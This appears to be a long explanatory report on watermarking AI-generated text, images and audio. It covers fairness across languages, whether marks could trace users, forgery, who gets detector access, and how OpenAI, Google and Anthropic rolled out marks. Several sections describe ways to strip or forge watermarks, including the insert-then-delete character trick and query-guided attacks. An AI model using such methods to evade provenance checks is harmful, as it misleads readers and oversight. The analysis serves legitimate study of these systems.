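This worry is easy to confuse with the well-known 2023 finding by Liang and colleagues that AI-text classifiers flagged non-native English writers unusually often. Nemecek and colleagues explain that these classifiers flag text that is predictable to a language model, as writing with a limited vocabulary tends to be. The finding doesn't carry over directly to watermark detectors because they ignore style, so a writer who has never used the AI should not trigger one, however simple their English.

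Watermarking can still put non-native writers at a disadvantage, because they may need more help. Xie and colleagues compared 8,884 English essays by non-native speakers with 385 by native speakers, after the same AI editing. The models changed the non-native speakers' essays more, which left a stronger watermark. A teacher who used one threshold for everyone would then flag non-native speakers more often, even if every student had obeyed the rules. However, the two sets of essays covered different topics, which may explain some of the gap.

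The detector is correct here, since the AI did choose more of the words. The unfairness comes from treating a strong signal as evidence of cheating. Teachers could set a separate threshold for non-native speakers, but Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Gets Flagged?* that this means classifying students by their background, which raises a privacy problem.

Watermarks may also work better in some languages than in others. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarks on three families of open models in 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. For each combination, they generated 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts of up to 200 tokens each. They set a single threshold for all languages, with an overall false positive rate of 1%.

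With base models, which continue a text and have no training in following instructions, the detector for SynthID-Text found at least 99% of marked texts in every language. The results were worse with instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, when these answered prompts written by native speakers:

| Instruction-tuned model | Average detection rate for SynthID-Text | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
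| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 79% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 91% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% | 42% |

SynthID-Text was the best of the six watermarks in this test. On all three models, though, a fake text in the language it handled worst would be noticeably more likely than average to escape detection. This harms that language's readers, who get less protection from AI-made text, rather than its writers.

English did not always have the highest detection rate. With one watermark on a base model, the detector found 82% of the marked texts in Hindi but only 17% in English. The language with the worst results varied with the watermark and the model, so a good result for one product is weak evidence that another will work well.

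The gaps tended to follow language families more than chance would predict, but this is weak evidence about whole families because six of the eight had only one language in the test. For three of the watermarks on base models, including SynthID-Text, the best predictor of detection was how reliably the model kept to the language of the prompt.

Setting a separate detection threshold for each language fixed some of the failures. One watermark on a base Gemma model had a detection rate of zero in all 11 languages, although marked texts nearly always scored higher than unmarked ones. Text in the wrong language had pushed the shared threshold far too high. With separate thresholds, the average detection rate rose to 80%. Unlike a threshold for non-native speakers, this needs no information about the writer, because software can recognise the language of the text.

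When all languages share a detection threshold, the overall false positive rate can also hide a concentration of false accusations in one language. In a test with equal numbers of texts in 11 languages, an overall rate of 1% could mean 1% in each language, or 11% in one and none in the others. If a developer publishes only the overall rate, speakers of the affected language have no way to know that they face a higher risk.

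The audit also compared how much each watermark changed the text. On base models, SynthID-Text and another distortion-free scheme changed it most, and the worst-affected language was never English. The changes were smaller on instruction-tuned models. The base-model results are hard to reconcile with the tests on English prose, where SynthID-Text had no more effect than a new random seed. But the audit's three measures record how far marked text differs from unmarked text, and a larger difference doesn't necessarily mean that readers would find the text worse.

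The best evidence for audio comes from AudioMarkBench, a 2024 benchmark that covered 25 languages. *Who Gets Flagged?* reports that certain alterations made detectors find a watermark in unmarked recordings of women more often than in those of men. For images, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no published study of whether detection varies with the people or cultures shown. Of the seven major benchmarks they examined for text, images, audio and video, only AudioMarkBench reported results by language or population group.

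Nobody has published such results for Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT. The open models in the language audit had at most 12 billion parameters, except in a small trial with a 72-billion-parameter model. Detection for the worst-served languages did not improve in that trial. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require developers to compare error rates across languages or groups of people, so developers may never measure the gaps unless a regulator or customer asks.

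### Could a mark identify the user?

Some of Claude's users suspected that its watermark secretly identified them. This is technically possible, and there are two main ways to do it.

**A watermark can carry a message**, such as a model version or an account number. In some schemes, the message determines which key or list of favoured words the software uses, and the detector recovers the message by finding the best fit. ClockMark can hide 32 bits in a text, enough to number about 4.3 billion accounts. SynthID-Text, as Google published it, carries no message, so its detector measures only how strongly the text matches the key.

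A company can give each customer a different watermarking key. The text then contains no hidden message, but the company can try each key until one fits. For example, it could trace an anonymous complaint to the employer whose account produced it.

Trying many keys requires much more text, because every key adds another chance of a false match. With a million customers and a false positive rate of 1% per key, about 10,000 keys would match by accident on average. To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, the rate for each key would have to be about one in 100 million. If the scores follow bell curves, a text would then have to be about six times as long as with a single key to have the same 50% chance of detection. Tracing is therefore realistic for a long report but much harder for a short message.

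Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key would allow anyone to recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI says that its public checking tool for images and audio does not identify who created the content. OpenAI's claim is narrower because it covers only what the tool reports, not everything the company could find out.

Outsiders can't confirm or refute such denials. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no external test can distinguish a system with one shared key from one with a key for each customer. To someone without the keys, the word choices look random in both cases. A public detector wouldn't settle the matter, since it could report only that a watermark was present while the company kept a list of which key belonged to whom. To prove that it doesn't track its users, Anthropic would have to let somebody audit how it manages its keys.

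Anthropic says that the Content Credentials on Claude's files, which are signed metadata, contain no identifying information either. This claim is easier to check, because anyone with a C2PA reader can open a credential and look.

A developer hardly needs a watermark to trace its users, which is the best reply to the fear of surveillance. If it logs every answer with the account that requested it, it can search the log for a suspicious passage. For someone worried about tracing, the first question is therefore how long the developer keeps its logs. A watermark that identified users would add a different risk, because it would stay in the text after the developer had deleted the log. Anyone who later obtained the keys and the customer list could use it to trace those users.

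### Forged marks

The harms so far can happen without anyone intending them, but forgery is deliberate.

A false mark can discredit something real. If a leaked memo or a photograph of a crime appears to carry an AI company's watermark, the people it incriminates can dismiss it as fake. Germani and Spitale warn of this, and the danger grows as people come to trust detectors. Forgery can also harm a developer by making it seem that its model wrote, for instance, instructions for a crime. It could also harm the supposed author, such as a student whose rival wants to get them into trouble.

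A low false positive rate does not protect against forged watermarks, because it measures only accidental matches. Even if a detector flags only one text in a million by accident, a skilled forger could still fool it every time.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) try to close this gap in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. They call a watermark unforgeable if no forger with realistic computing power can produce a text that the detector accepts but is very different from everything the model wrote for that forger. This must hold even if the forger has collected many marked answers and can use the detector freely.

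An ordinary digital signature prevents forgery, but it fails when a single character changes, so correcting one typo could destroy the proof of where the text came from. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) notes this weakness in earlier unforgeable watermarks.

Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with one that tolerates small changes. It works as follows:

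1. The model writes its answer in blocks of equal length.
2. After each block, the software computes a summary that can later be used to test whether another block is similar, and signs the summary with a secret key.
3. It hides the signed summary in the word choices of the next block.
4. The detector reads the summary from each block, checks the signature, and tests whether the block before it is close enough to the original.

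A forger can't sign a new summary without the secret key. Reusing an old summary doesn't help either, because the forged text would have to resemble the block the summary describes.

The scheme can also recover most of the model's original wording from an edited copy. This would help with some disputes over co-written text, since a teacher could see what the AI had written and what the student had changed. Some writers would lose more than they gained, because anyone able to run the recovery tool could also see the words they had replaced.

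The guarantee has limits even in theory. It covers only text that is far from the model's output, so someone can still reverse the meaning of a sentence in a genuine answer by changing one word, and the detector would accept the result. Recovering the original would expose the change, but a reader who saw only the positive result would not know about it. The guarantee also excludes the final block, because no later block holds its signature.

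The watermark is much less robust to ordinary editing than its name might suggest. It tolerates substitutions, but inserting or deleting a word shifts the text after it, so the blocks no longer line up. The known ways of reliably hiding the signatures also need high-entropy text, so the scheme is poorly suited to code and short factual answers. Lin and colleagues present it as an initial step and prove its properties mathematically, but they do not test it on a working chatbot.

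Extending the idea to pictures is difficult because software has to decide when two pictures are similar. An earlier proposal used neural networks for this, but its designers found that the networks could treat pictures that look quite different to a person as near matches, so a forged picture could pass the test.

An unforgeable watermark would not help the student whose essay Claude translated, because Claude did produce the translation. It would mainly protect developers from blame for things their models never wrote, and other people from forged evidence. Until such schemes are practical, a developer that keeps logs can check whether its system produced a disputed text, but the public has to trust the developer's answer.

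Lin and colleagues describe two versions of their watermark. In the first, the developer keeps the detection key secret, and the watermark survives changes to a fixed share of each block. In the second, anyone can run the detector but can't forge the watermark, which survives changes to a smaller share of each block as the blocks get longer.

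## Who should be able to detect and check the marks?

Text watermarks that anyone can detect but nobody can forge are still at the research stage. The ones companies use today depend on a secret key, so each company has to decide who may use its detector and how detailed its results should be.

If nobody outside the company can read a mark, the public gains very little from it. AFP could use SynthID to debunk Weber's picture of Maduro because Google let outsiders check for the mark. Outsiders have much less ability to check text. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise …* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson was "gratified" to see the EU's law pass but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

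### What an open detector gives an attacker

A company can open a watermark to outside scrutiny by publishing how it works, letting people submit content to the detector, or publishing the key. Publishing the method does little harm if the security depends on the key, but if it depends on keeping the method secret, the protection ends once people learn the method. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The organisers hid instructions in the PDFs of submitted papers to catch reviewers who broke the rules on using language models. They found hundreds of violations, but noted that a reviewer who knew about the hidden instructions could easily get around them.

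Publishing the key is much riskier, because with most watermarks the same key both adds the mark and detects it. Anyone who knows which words are on the green list can write a text full of them.

Letting people query a detector falls between these two. Researchers have long assumed that it helps attackers, and Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026). They tried to remove the watermark from 1,000 answers generated by an open model, each about 360 tokens long, and to forge it on 1,000 answers written by people. They compared attackers with no detector, attackers who got a yes or no from one, and attackers who saw a score for every token. The detector's false positive rate was 0.1%.

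These were the success rates against Meta's TextSeal watermark:

| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewording the whole text | 82% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the words | 7% | 8% | 98% |
| Forgery by rewording the whole text | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48% |

Rewording the text removed the watermark most of the time, even when the attacker had no access to a detector. A detector that answered only yes or no helped somewhat, because the attacker could try stronger and stronger rewordings and stop at the first one that worked, which also kept the text closer to the original. Yes-or-no answers made almost no difference to forgery. Scores for each token helped the attacker far more, since they showed exactly which words to change.

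A single overall score is nearly as revealing, because an attacker can change one word, submit the text again and compare the results. A company that opens its detector to everyone should therefore report a verdict rather than a score, although honest users then can't tell a borderline result from an overwhelming one. Delbianco and colleagues recommend allowing "inconclusive" as a third answer, which would presumably reveal a little more than yes or no but much less than a score.

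The experiment probably understates what a patient attacker could do. Its attacker used the detector's yes-or-no answers only to decide when to stop, but someone with unlimited queries might use them to learn the watermark's pattern, so query limits are still worthwhile. The results also cover only text. An attacker can reword a paragraph with little loss, but heavy changes can spoil a picture, so a detector's feedback may be more useful to someone attacking a picture's watermark.

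### Closed detectors and vetted users

Under the most closed option, only the developer can run the detector. Attackers get no feedback from it, and the developer can still use the mark, for instance to keep its own output out of its training data. Everyone else has to trust the developer to look for the mark and report honestly what it finds. The AI Act's detection duty rules this option out for companies that serve the EU.

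Under vetted access, a company gives its detector to people it has approved. Google's *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form*, last updated in June 2026, shows how vetting worked before Google opened its detector to the public. Applicants had to be active journalists or verification professionals and apply from a work email address linked to a Google account. Google referred everyone else to the Gemini app. A freelance journalist without a newsroom address would not have qualified.

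Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview in early December. Those eligible include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act can also use it. Anthropic says it plans to widen access. Claude's watermark appears wherever Claude is available, but Anthropic lists only EU civil society groups as eligible, so a campaign group in Brazil may receive marked text it cannot check.

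If the company vets users, professionals can read the mark, and the company can cut off anyone who misuses the detector. The public has to trust the company to choose users fairly, and the approved users to behave well. Huang and colleagues point out that an approved user could go beyond the agreed purpose. An employer's compliance team might get access to check published reports, for example, and then use the detector on employees' private drafts.

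Developers restrict access to detectors mainly because a detector could help people remove or forge the mark, and because honest users may misread the results. OpenAI emphasises the limits of the technology when explaining its phased approach to text, and says that views about the "benefits and responsible uses" of watermarks are still developing.

For text, Milis and colleagues' results weaken the first reason, provided that the detector returns only yes or no. The second is stronger, because detectors miss many short or edited passages and a positive result doesn't show who wrote the text. But vetting doesn't solve this problem, because schools are among the eligible organisations, and a school that misreads a result can punish a student who has no access to the detector. Companies could reduce this imbalance by letting an accused person have the text checked independently, without opening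 the detector to everyone.

### Public checkers with limits

Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October. For more than a year before that, only selected testers could use it, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The detector finds SynthID marks in pictures, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Simons expected Apple to follow soon. Users have to sign in, daily limits apply, and the terms forbid automated bulk checking, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

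The portal lets anyone check a suspicious picture, including the person it shows, but it also gives attackers feedback they can use. Its usage limits slow an attack, though someone could get around them by opening several accounts. For video and audio, the portal reports which segments carry the mark. This helps an honest user find an altered passage, but it also gives attackers more information than a yes or no would.

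Query limits also make the detector harder to audit. The portal publishes no accuracy rates. If a tester checks n unmarked pictures and finds no false positives, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 pictures with no false positives, which is impractical to do by hand under a daily upload limit. The EU's Code provides for free researcher access with no limit on requests, which would solve this if companies grant it in practice.

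The closest published figure comes from Google's own researchers, who tested a version of the image watermark meant for outside partners. Rijo reports that they detected it 99.72% of the time after the worst of a set of alterations, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method reached 83.37%. These results don't show how the public portal performs.

Users must also trust Google with whatever they check. The portal deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. A journalist with a leaked photograph may not want to send it to a technology company. A public text detector would raise a different privacy problem. Huang and colleagues warn that anyone could scan a person's posts to find out which topics they use AI for.

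The three developers' policies in early December 2026 were:

| Developer | Pictures, sound and files | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID Detector, open to anyone who signs in | The public portal does not accept text |
| OpenAI | Public checker for images and audio; a rate-limited service for developers | Approved researchers and organisations |
| Anthropic | Free public checker for Claude's Content Credentials | Private preview for eligible organisations |

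Anthropic can safely let everyone check its Content Credentials, because checking a signature doesn't reveal the secret key needed to forge one.

### Publishing half the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise for text, based on an idea other researchers suggested for video in 1997. The software switches at random between two keys, as TextSeal already does. The company lets the public use a detector for one key, keeps the other key secret, and uses both for its own checks.

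An attacker who relies on the public detector mainly changes the public half of the signal. The two halves should be about equally strong in text that nobody has tampered with, so a much stronger public half may mean that somebody forged the mark, and a much weaker one may mean that somebody tried to remove it.

To test for this, the software subtracts the private score from the public score at each position and adds up the differences. In untouched text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The software therefore flips their signs at random 50,000 times and counts how many of the new totals are at least as extreme as the original. If the count is below 50, it reports tampering, which limits false alarms to about one in a thousand.

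The public detector is weaker because it uses only half the signal. When Milis and colleagues replaced 20% of the words in marked texts without consulting a detector, the public detector missed 62.5% of the texts, while detection using both halves missed 27%.

The protection is also only partial if the public detector gives scores, as it would if the company published the key. A forger who saw the scores, knew about the tampering test and took care not to unbalance the halves fooled the public detector almost every time. In up to 45% of cases, the forged text also passed the company's full check. When the detector answered only yes or no, careful attackers did no better overall than those without a detector. The safest version is therefore a service that gives only a yes-or-no verdict from the public half, but other companies could not then run the detector on their own computers.

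Only the company, or partners it licenses, can run the full check. If someone's writing carried a forged mark, the public check would come back positive, and the writer would need the company's help to disprove the result.

The tampering test also creates a new kind of false accusation. If both tests have a false positive rate of 0.1%, the company would wrongly report about ten of 10,000 unmarked essays as watermarked, and wrongly suspect about ten more of having had a watermark removed. A disciplinary panel may consider removing a watermark worse than using AI.

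### Public keys that cannot forge

A more ambitious approach separates the ability to check a mark from the ability to make one. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the detector, from public verifiability, where anyone can check a mark but only an authorised party can create a valid one. A published green list would allow only public detection.

In *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues (2023) use one neural network to add the watermark and another to detect it. A company can publish the detector, and attackers would still find it difficult to work out how to add the watermark. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the detector could easily remove the watermark through repeated trials.

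*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a digital signature in generated text so that anyone can verify it with a public key. False positives should practically never happen, because an unmarked text would have to contain a valid signature by accident. Readers could run the check themselves, though they would still have to trust the model's developer to keep the signing key safe.

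The main drawback is lower robustness. The detector can only read the signature if it survives in the text, and Milis and colleagues note that this requires an unbroken stretch of the original wording. A common type of signature is also 512 bits long. A choice between two equally likely words can hold at most one bit, so the text would need at least 512 such choices, far more than a typical chatbot answer offers.

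For pictures, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete solution must achieve. Let sk be the secret key, pk the public key, x a picture and T any permitted edit, such as compression. The watermark is robust if

Pr[Detect(pk, T(Watermark(sk, x))) = true] ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a very small number. In words, the detector almost always recognises a marked picture after a permitted edit. The watermark is unforgeable if someone who has the public key and can request any number of marked pictures has at most a probability of ε of making the detector accept anything except a permitted variation of those pictures.

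The two conditions conflict in practice. Permitting more edits makes the mark more robust, but it also means the detector will accept more altered pictures as authentic. If cropping is permitted, for example, the detector will accept a picture even if someone has cropped out an important person.

The proposed design signs a summary of the picture that should stay nearly the same after permitted edits, then hides the summary and its signature in the picture. As already described for unforgeable picture marks, its weak point is that the neural networks can produce matching summaries for very different pictures.

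Public keys would let outsiders check marks with the least reliance on the company, but for now they require long texts or summaries that resist forgery. Heavy editing already removes most of the signal from existing text watermarks, so a company that switched to a more fragile mark would have even less to detect.

### Keys that work on only some content

Huang and colleagues propose a way to give outsiders a detection key without letting them test everything. They call it attribute-based watermarking:

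1. A classifier gives each piece of output a label, such as "medicine" or "finance".
2. The software combines this label with the company's master key to produce a separate secret for that label, which determines the watermark.
3. The company issues a restricted key that can produce the secrets for some labels but not others.
4. Someone with a restricted key can detect the watermark in content with a permitted label. Other marked content looks unmarked to them.

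At a conference, for instance, the organisers could give each area chair a key that detects AI text only in papers on the chair's own subject. If a chair lost or misused the key, the damage would be limited to that subject. A chair could still misuse the key on papers within the subject, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The company keeps the master key, so outsiders still have to trust it to label content sensibly and issue keys fairly.

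This control also limits robustness. The mathematical guarantee holds when someone replaces a small share of the symbols. Huang and colleagues treat two texts of different lengths as infinitely far apart, so inserting or deleting a single token puts a text outside the guarantee, although the detector might still find the mark.

The label must also survive editing. If a few changed words lead the classifier to label a medical text as "finance", the mark can no longer be detected with a key for medicine. Like other text watermarks, the scheme also needs the model's output to have high entropy. Huang and colleagues have built a prototype, but editing a real document almost always changes its length, so the scheme is better suited to checking copied text than revised text.

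### Claims that outsiders cannot check

People can use a detector to check a piece of content, but not to check whether the company's claims about its watermark are true. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main failure of governance is the inability to check these claims, rather than watermarking itself.

Their main evidence is the reaction to Claude's watermark in August 2026. Some users complained that it was easy to remove and therefore useless, others that it was impossible to escape. These complaints can't both be right, and existing research fully supports neither, but nobody outside Anthropic could test the actual system. Within a week, a tool that claimed to remove the watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, though there was no published evidence that it worked. Milis and colleagues later found that the tool's only useful step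 was ordinary rewording by another AI model.

Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims into three classes by what it would take to settle them:

| What is needed | Example of a claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Inspecting the text and counting the tokens |
| The developer's cooperation | The watermark does not harm the output | Pairs of answers from the deployed model with and without the watermark |
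| New institutions | The watermark cannot identify the user | An independent audit of the keys |

Some claims belong to more than one class. Anyone can test the public version of SynthID-Text on an open model, as Nemecek and colleagues did, but only Anthropic can show how its own version affects Claude. In much of the public argument, people treated evidence about the method as if it settled questions about Claude.

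They set out five requirements:

1. Developers should release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score and the thresholds behind its verdicts.
2. They should disclose the settings of the watermark they use, including its strength and whether it switches off when entropy is low.
3. Accredited auditors should examine how developers manage their keys. Detectors should have published error rates, and people should be able to dispute a result without relying on the developer alone.
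4. Everyone should use a common test protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. Companies should share an interface for checking text, and should agree how to keep the watermark and the signed metadata consistent after editing.

A developer could meet the first two on its own. It can produce matched outputs by switching the watermark off for a test, so Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the lack of evidence reflects a decision rather than a technical obstacle. The other three need bodies or agreements that don't yet exist. The AI Act lets the Commission make common rules binding if the Code proves inadequate, but as of September this had not produced a usable test protocol.

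The first requirement conflicts with Milis and colleagues' findings if everyone gets the scores, because scores help attackers far more than verdicts do. Giving scores to accredited researchers and verdicts to the public would resolve the conflict, and Nemecek and colleagues also allow for this. Releasing matched outputs is less risky, though Milis and colleagues mention a method of forging text-distorting watermarks that learns from pairs of marked and unmarked texts. A company could limit this risk by giving researchers a few hundred pairs under an agreement instead of publishing a large collection.

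An independent audit could determine whether a company uses its watermarks to track users, while keeping the keys hidden from attackers. But outsiders would have to trust the auditor, and the company could change its keys afterward. Readers would also still need a detector to check a particular text.

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. *DHMark* describes PVMark, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement true without revealing the information behind it. A company could prove that it had run its secret-key detector correctly on a text without disclosing the key. The proof would show that the company hadn't made up the verdict, but not that it had no other keys for individual customers.

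The argument that the main failure is the public's inability to verify claims about watermarks is most convincing for quality and tracking, where the company knows the facts and the public doesn't. It is weaker for removal. OpenAI's own published tests of textGrain confirmed that modest editing defeats the detector most of the time. Independent checks would make such figures more trustworthy, but they wouldn't make the watermark harder to remove.

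### Could companies publish their settings?

Nemecek and colleagues say that companies could safely publish their watermark settings, because the settings reveal nothing about the key and the attacks that succeed don't use them. The evidence supports this for attacks that remove the watermark. Rewording removed it in 82% of Milis and colleagues' tests, and the attacker needed no information about the settings.

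Forgery depends more on the settings. Milis and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no detector and learns the pattern from a large collection of marked text. It forged the mark on most texts when each seed came from the previous two tokens, but on at most 3% when each seed came from the previous three. If a company published the number of tokens it uses, a forger would know whether the attack was worth trying. Nemecek and colleagues don't include this number in their list of settings to disclose, and a forger could find out whether the attack works by trying it. If a watermark is safe only while the number is secret, the company should probably increase it, although this makes the mark less robust to editing.

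Anthropic says that several older Claude models may not reliably mark text when a customer changes certain generation settings, such as the temperature. Researchers and fact-checkers need to know this to interpret a negative result, but it is equally useful to someone who wants unmarked text.

Disclosing the settings that Nemecek and colleagues most want to see is less risky. If Anthropic disclosed what share of Claude's code, prose and short answers is unmarked because the entropy is too low, someone trying to evade detection would learn little, since Anthropic already says that code carries less of the signal. But regulators could tell whether the company is marking most of Claude's text or only the part that is easiest to mark.

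## Why have OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made different choices?

Google has watermarked text in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. OpenAI had a working text watermark before then but did not release one until October 2026. Anthropic began marking text in August 2026. All three have acknowledged that rewording weakens such marks. They weighed the drawbacks differently, and they probably also expected to lose different amounts of business by marking text.

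### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

On 4 August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a reliable way to tell when someone had used ChatGPT to write an essay. Staff had debated the project for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. Language Log quotes one of the newspaper's sources: "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

The newspaper reported that the method was claimed to be 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* describes this as near-perfect. The figure means little without a false positive rate and the amount of editing. The detector for textGrain, the watermark OpenAI eventually released, found about 80% of short psychology passages. The two figures may describe different watermarks and different lengths of text, so they don't show that the technology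 got worse.

In a worldwide survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one, according to internal documents quoted by Willison (2024). Among ChatGPT's users, however, 69% expected false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

These results are compatible because the two surveys asked different people. Teachers, editors and readers gain from being able to recognise AI text, whether or not they are OpenAI's customers, but a detector would flag the customers' own work.

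In public, OpenAI gave other reasons. It said the method was highly accurate and survived "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but that "globalized tampering" made it "trivial" for bad actors to get around. Its examples were machine translation, rewording by another AI model, and asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting it. OpenAI also cited the risk of stigma for non-native English speakers and, according to Nemecek and colleagues, the number of false accusations to expect at such a scale.

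The special-character trick requires no rewriting. The user has ChatGPT put, for example, an asterisk after every word, then deletes the asterisks. If the watermark takes its seeds from the preceding tokens, as OpenAI's early prototype did, the asterisks help determine every seed. Without them, the detector computes different seeds and finds no pattern, even though ChatGPT chose every remaining word.

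These technical reasons were sound, and OpenAI's tests of textGrain two years later showed how much rewording can damage a watermark. But these reasons apply to text watermarks in general, and Google launched one that same year, so they cannot fully explain why OpenAI held back. OpenAI did not publicly cite the fear of losing users, though Search Engine Journal lists user resistance as one of the two causes of the decision. Outsiders can't tell how much that fear influenced the decision.

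OpenAI said it was still considering the watermark while it researched alternatives, including metadata. Some people suspected it was secretly marking outputs anyway. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in 2025 people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI said were a by-product of training.

### Google marked text first

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced in May 2024 that SynthID could mark text and video. Google said the hard part was marking text without compromising its quality, accuracy or creativity. It said the technique could be used on text as short as three sentences.

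That was optimistic if it meant reliable detection. Three sentences usually come to well under 200 tokens, and even at 200 tokens, Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed most watermarked passages.

Google put its SynthID text watermark into Gemini's consumer products, published the method in the journal *Nature* and released the code. Developers then added it to a widely used library of open models. This openness helped SynthID spread, since Anthropic could base Claude's watermark on the published method. SynthID for pictures and sound spread through partnerships with companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia.

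Google took a smaller commercial risk than OpenAI would have with a text detector for schools. Google's public portal still doesn't accept text, so a teacher could not have used it to accuse a student of copying from Gemini. A watermark that outsiders can't detect causes users little trouble, but it also does little for disclosure.

A company can still benefit from marking its models' output even if no rival does. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) quotes the software developer Donn Felker, who pointed out that marks help developers keep their models' own output out of training data. He compared training on that output to a "snake eating itself".

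On 14 August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible marks from its AI content, while keeping the invisible SynthID watermark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). This makes little difference to someone like Weber, who cropped the mark off his fake picture of Maduro. It matters more for pictures that people share without meaning to deceive, because the visible mark was the only one a viewer could notice without software. The EU's Code allows the change, since it makes visible labels optional for developers.

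### OpenAI marked pictures and sound before text

OpenAI was much more willing to mark other kinds of content. In 2024 it began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images, and it later did the same for newer image tools and its video generator, Sora. It also joined C2PA's steering committee. Sora's videos had visible watermarks, and recordings from OpenAI's speech generator, Voice Engine, had an audio watermark.

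OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to its images on 19 May 2026 and to its audio on 31 July. In its May announcement, OpenAI said that people should be able to understand where media comes from, so that they can interpret it with more confidence. It didn't mention the law, but three weeks later the EU's Code came out, which requires both metadata and a watermark on images and audio. OpenAI may have been preparing for the Code as well as acting on its stated reason.

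The day after the Code appeared, OpenAI endorsed it in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), saying that people should have context about what they see online. In August, its help page still described provenance signals for text as a goal.

On 5 October it announced textGrain, with different rules for different customers:

- **ChatGPT and Codex**, OpenAI's coding agent, mark text by default for eligible users in the EU, on every subscription plan. OpenAI planned to introduce this over several weeks.
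- **Businesses that build on OpenAI's models** can switch the watermark on for some models, anywhere in the world. Otherwise it stays off.

OpenAI said that starting in one region "gives us room to learn from real-world use and feedback". It also said businesses could decide how watermarking fits their legal obligations. According to Rijo, OpenAI did not say which models the option covers or what makes a ChatGPT user's text eligible.

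That shifts some responsibility to OpenAI's customers. A company that sells its own chatbot in the EU is a provider under the AI Act, even if the chatbot runs on OpenAI's model. If the company never switches textGrain on and has no other watermark, it is responsible for the unmarked text.

OpenAI has remained doubtful about text watermarks. In 2024 it thought their benefits too uncertain to justify the harm, and in 2026 it still called the technology early and limited. It now marks text by default only where the law requires it. The blogger Reece (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's global approach, called even the EU rollout "largely misguided", and hoped OpenAI wouldn't expand it.

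### Anthropic marks text everywhere

Anthropic disclosed its text watermark on a help page in the second week of August 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took this as a sign that the company saw the watermark as legal compliance rather than a new feature. Every Claude model launched on or after 2 August would mark its text worldwide, and users could not switch this off. Anthropic later added the watermark to older models, and by early December it listed text watermarks for 19 models. The watermarks also appear when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

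Anthropic says it watermarks text because of the EU AI Act. It also marks text outside the EU because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region", it wrote on 14 August, adding that it would continue to evaluate other approaches.

Raschka found this puzzling. The software applies the watermark as the model generates text, so Anthropic doesn't need a separately trained model for Europe and could presumably turn on the watermark only for European users. A reader replied that the AI Act covers Anthropic because it sells Claude in the EU and because people there may use Claude's output.

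OpenAI's rollout two months later showed that a company can limit marking by region, at least in its own apps. But a consultant in New York may write a report with Claude for a client in Paris, and a business that builds on Claude may serve users in many countries without telling Anthropic where each one is. OpenAI leaves such cases to its business customers, an approach that may leave some text unmarked even though the law covers it. Anthropic could have done the same, but it chose to mark text globally, including some that the law doesn't cover, rather than take that risk.

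Anthropic also marks more kinds of text than the AI Act requires, since the Act exempts standard editing such as grammar correction. The technology site Ars Technica called this approach "nuke it from orbit", according to The Next Web. The watermark affects every word the model chooses, whatever the user asked for, but a light correction leaves little for a detector to find.

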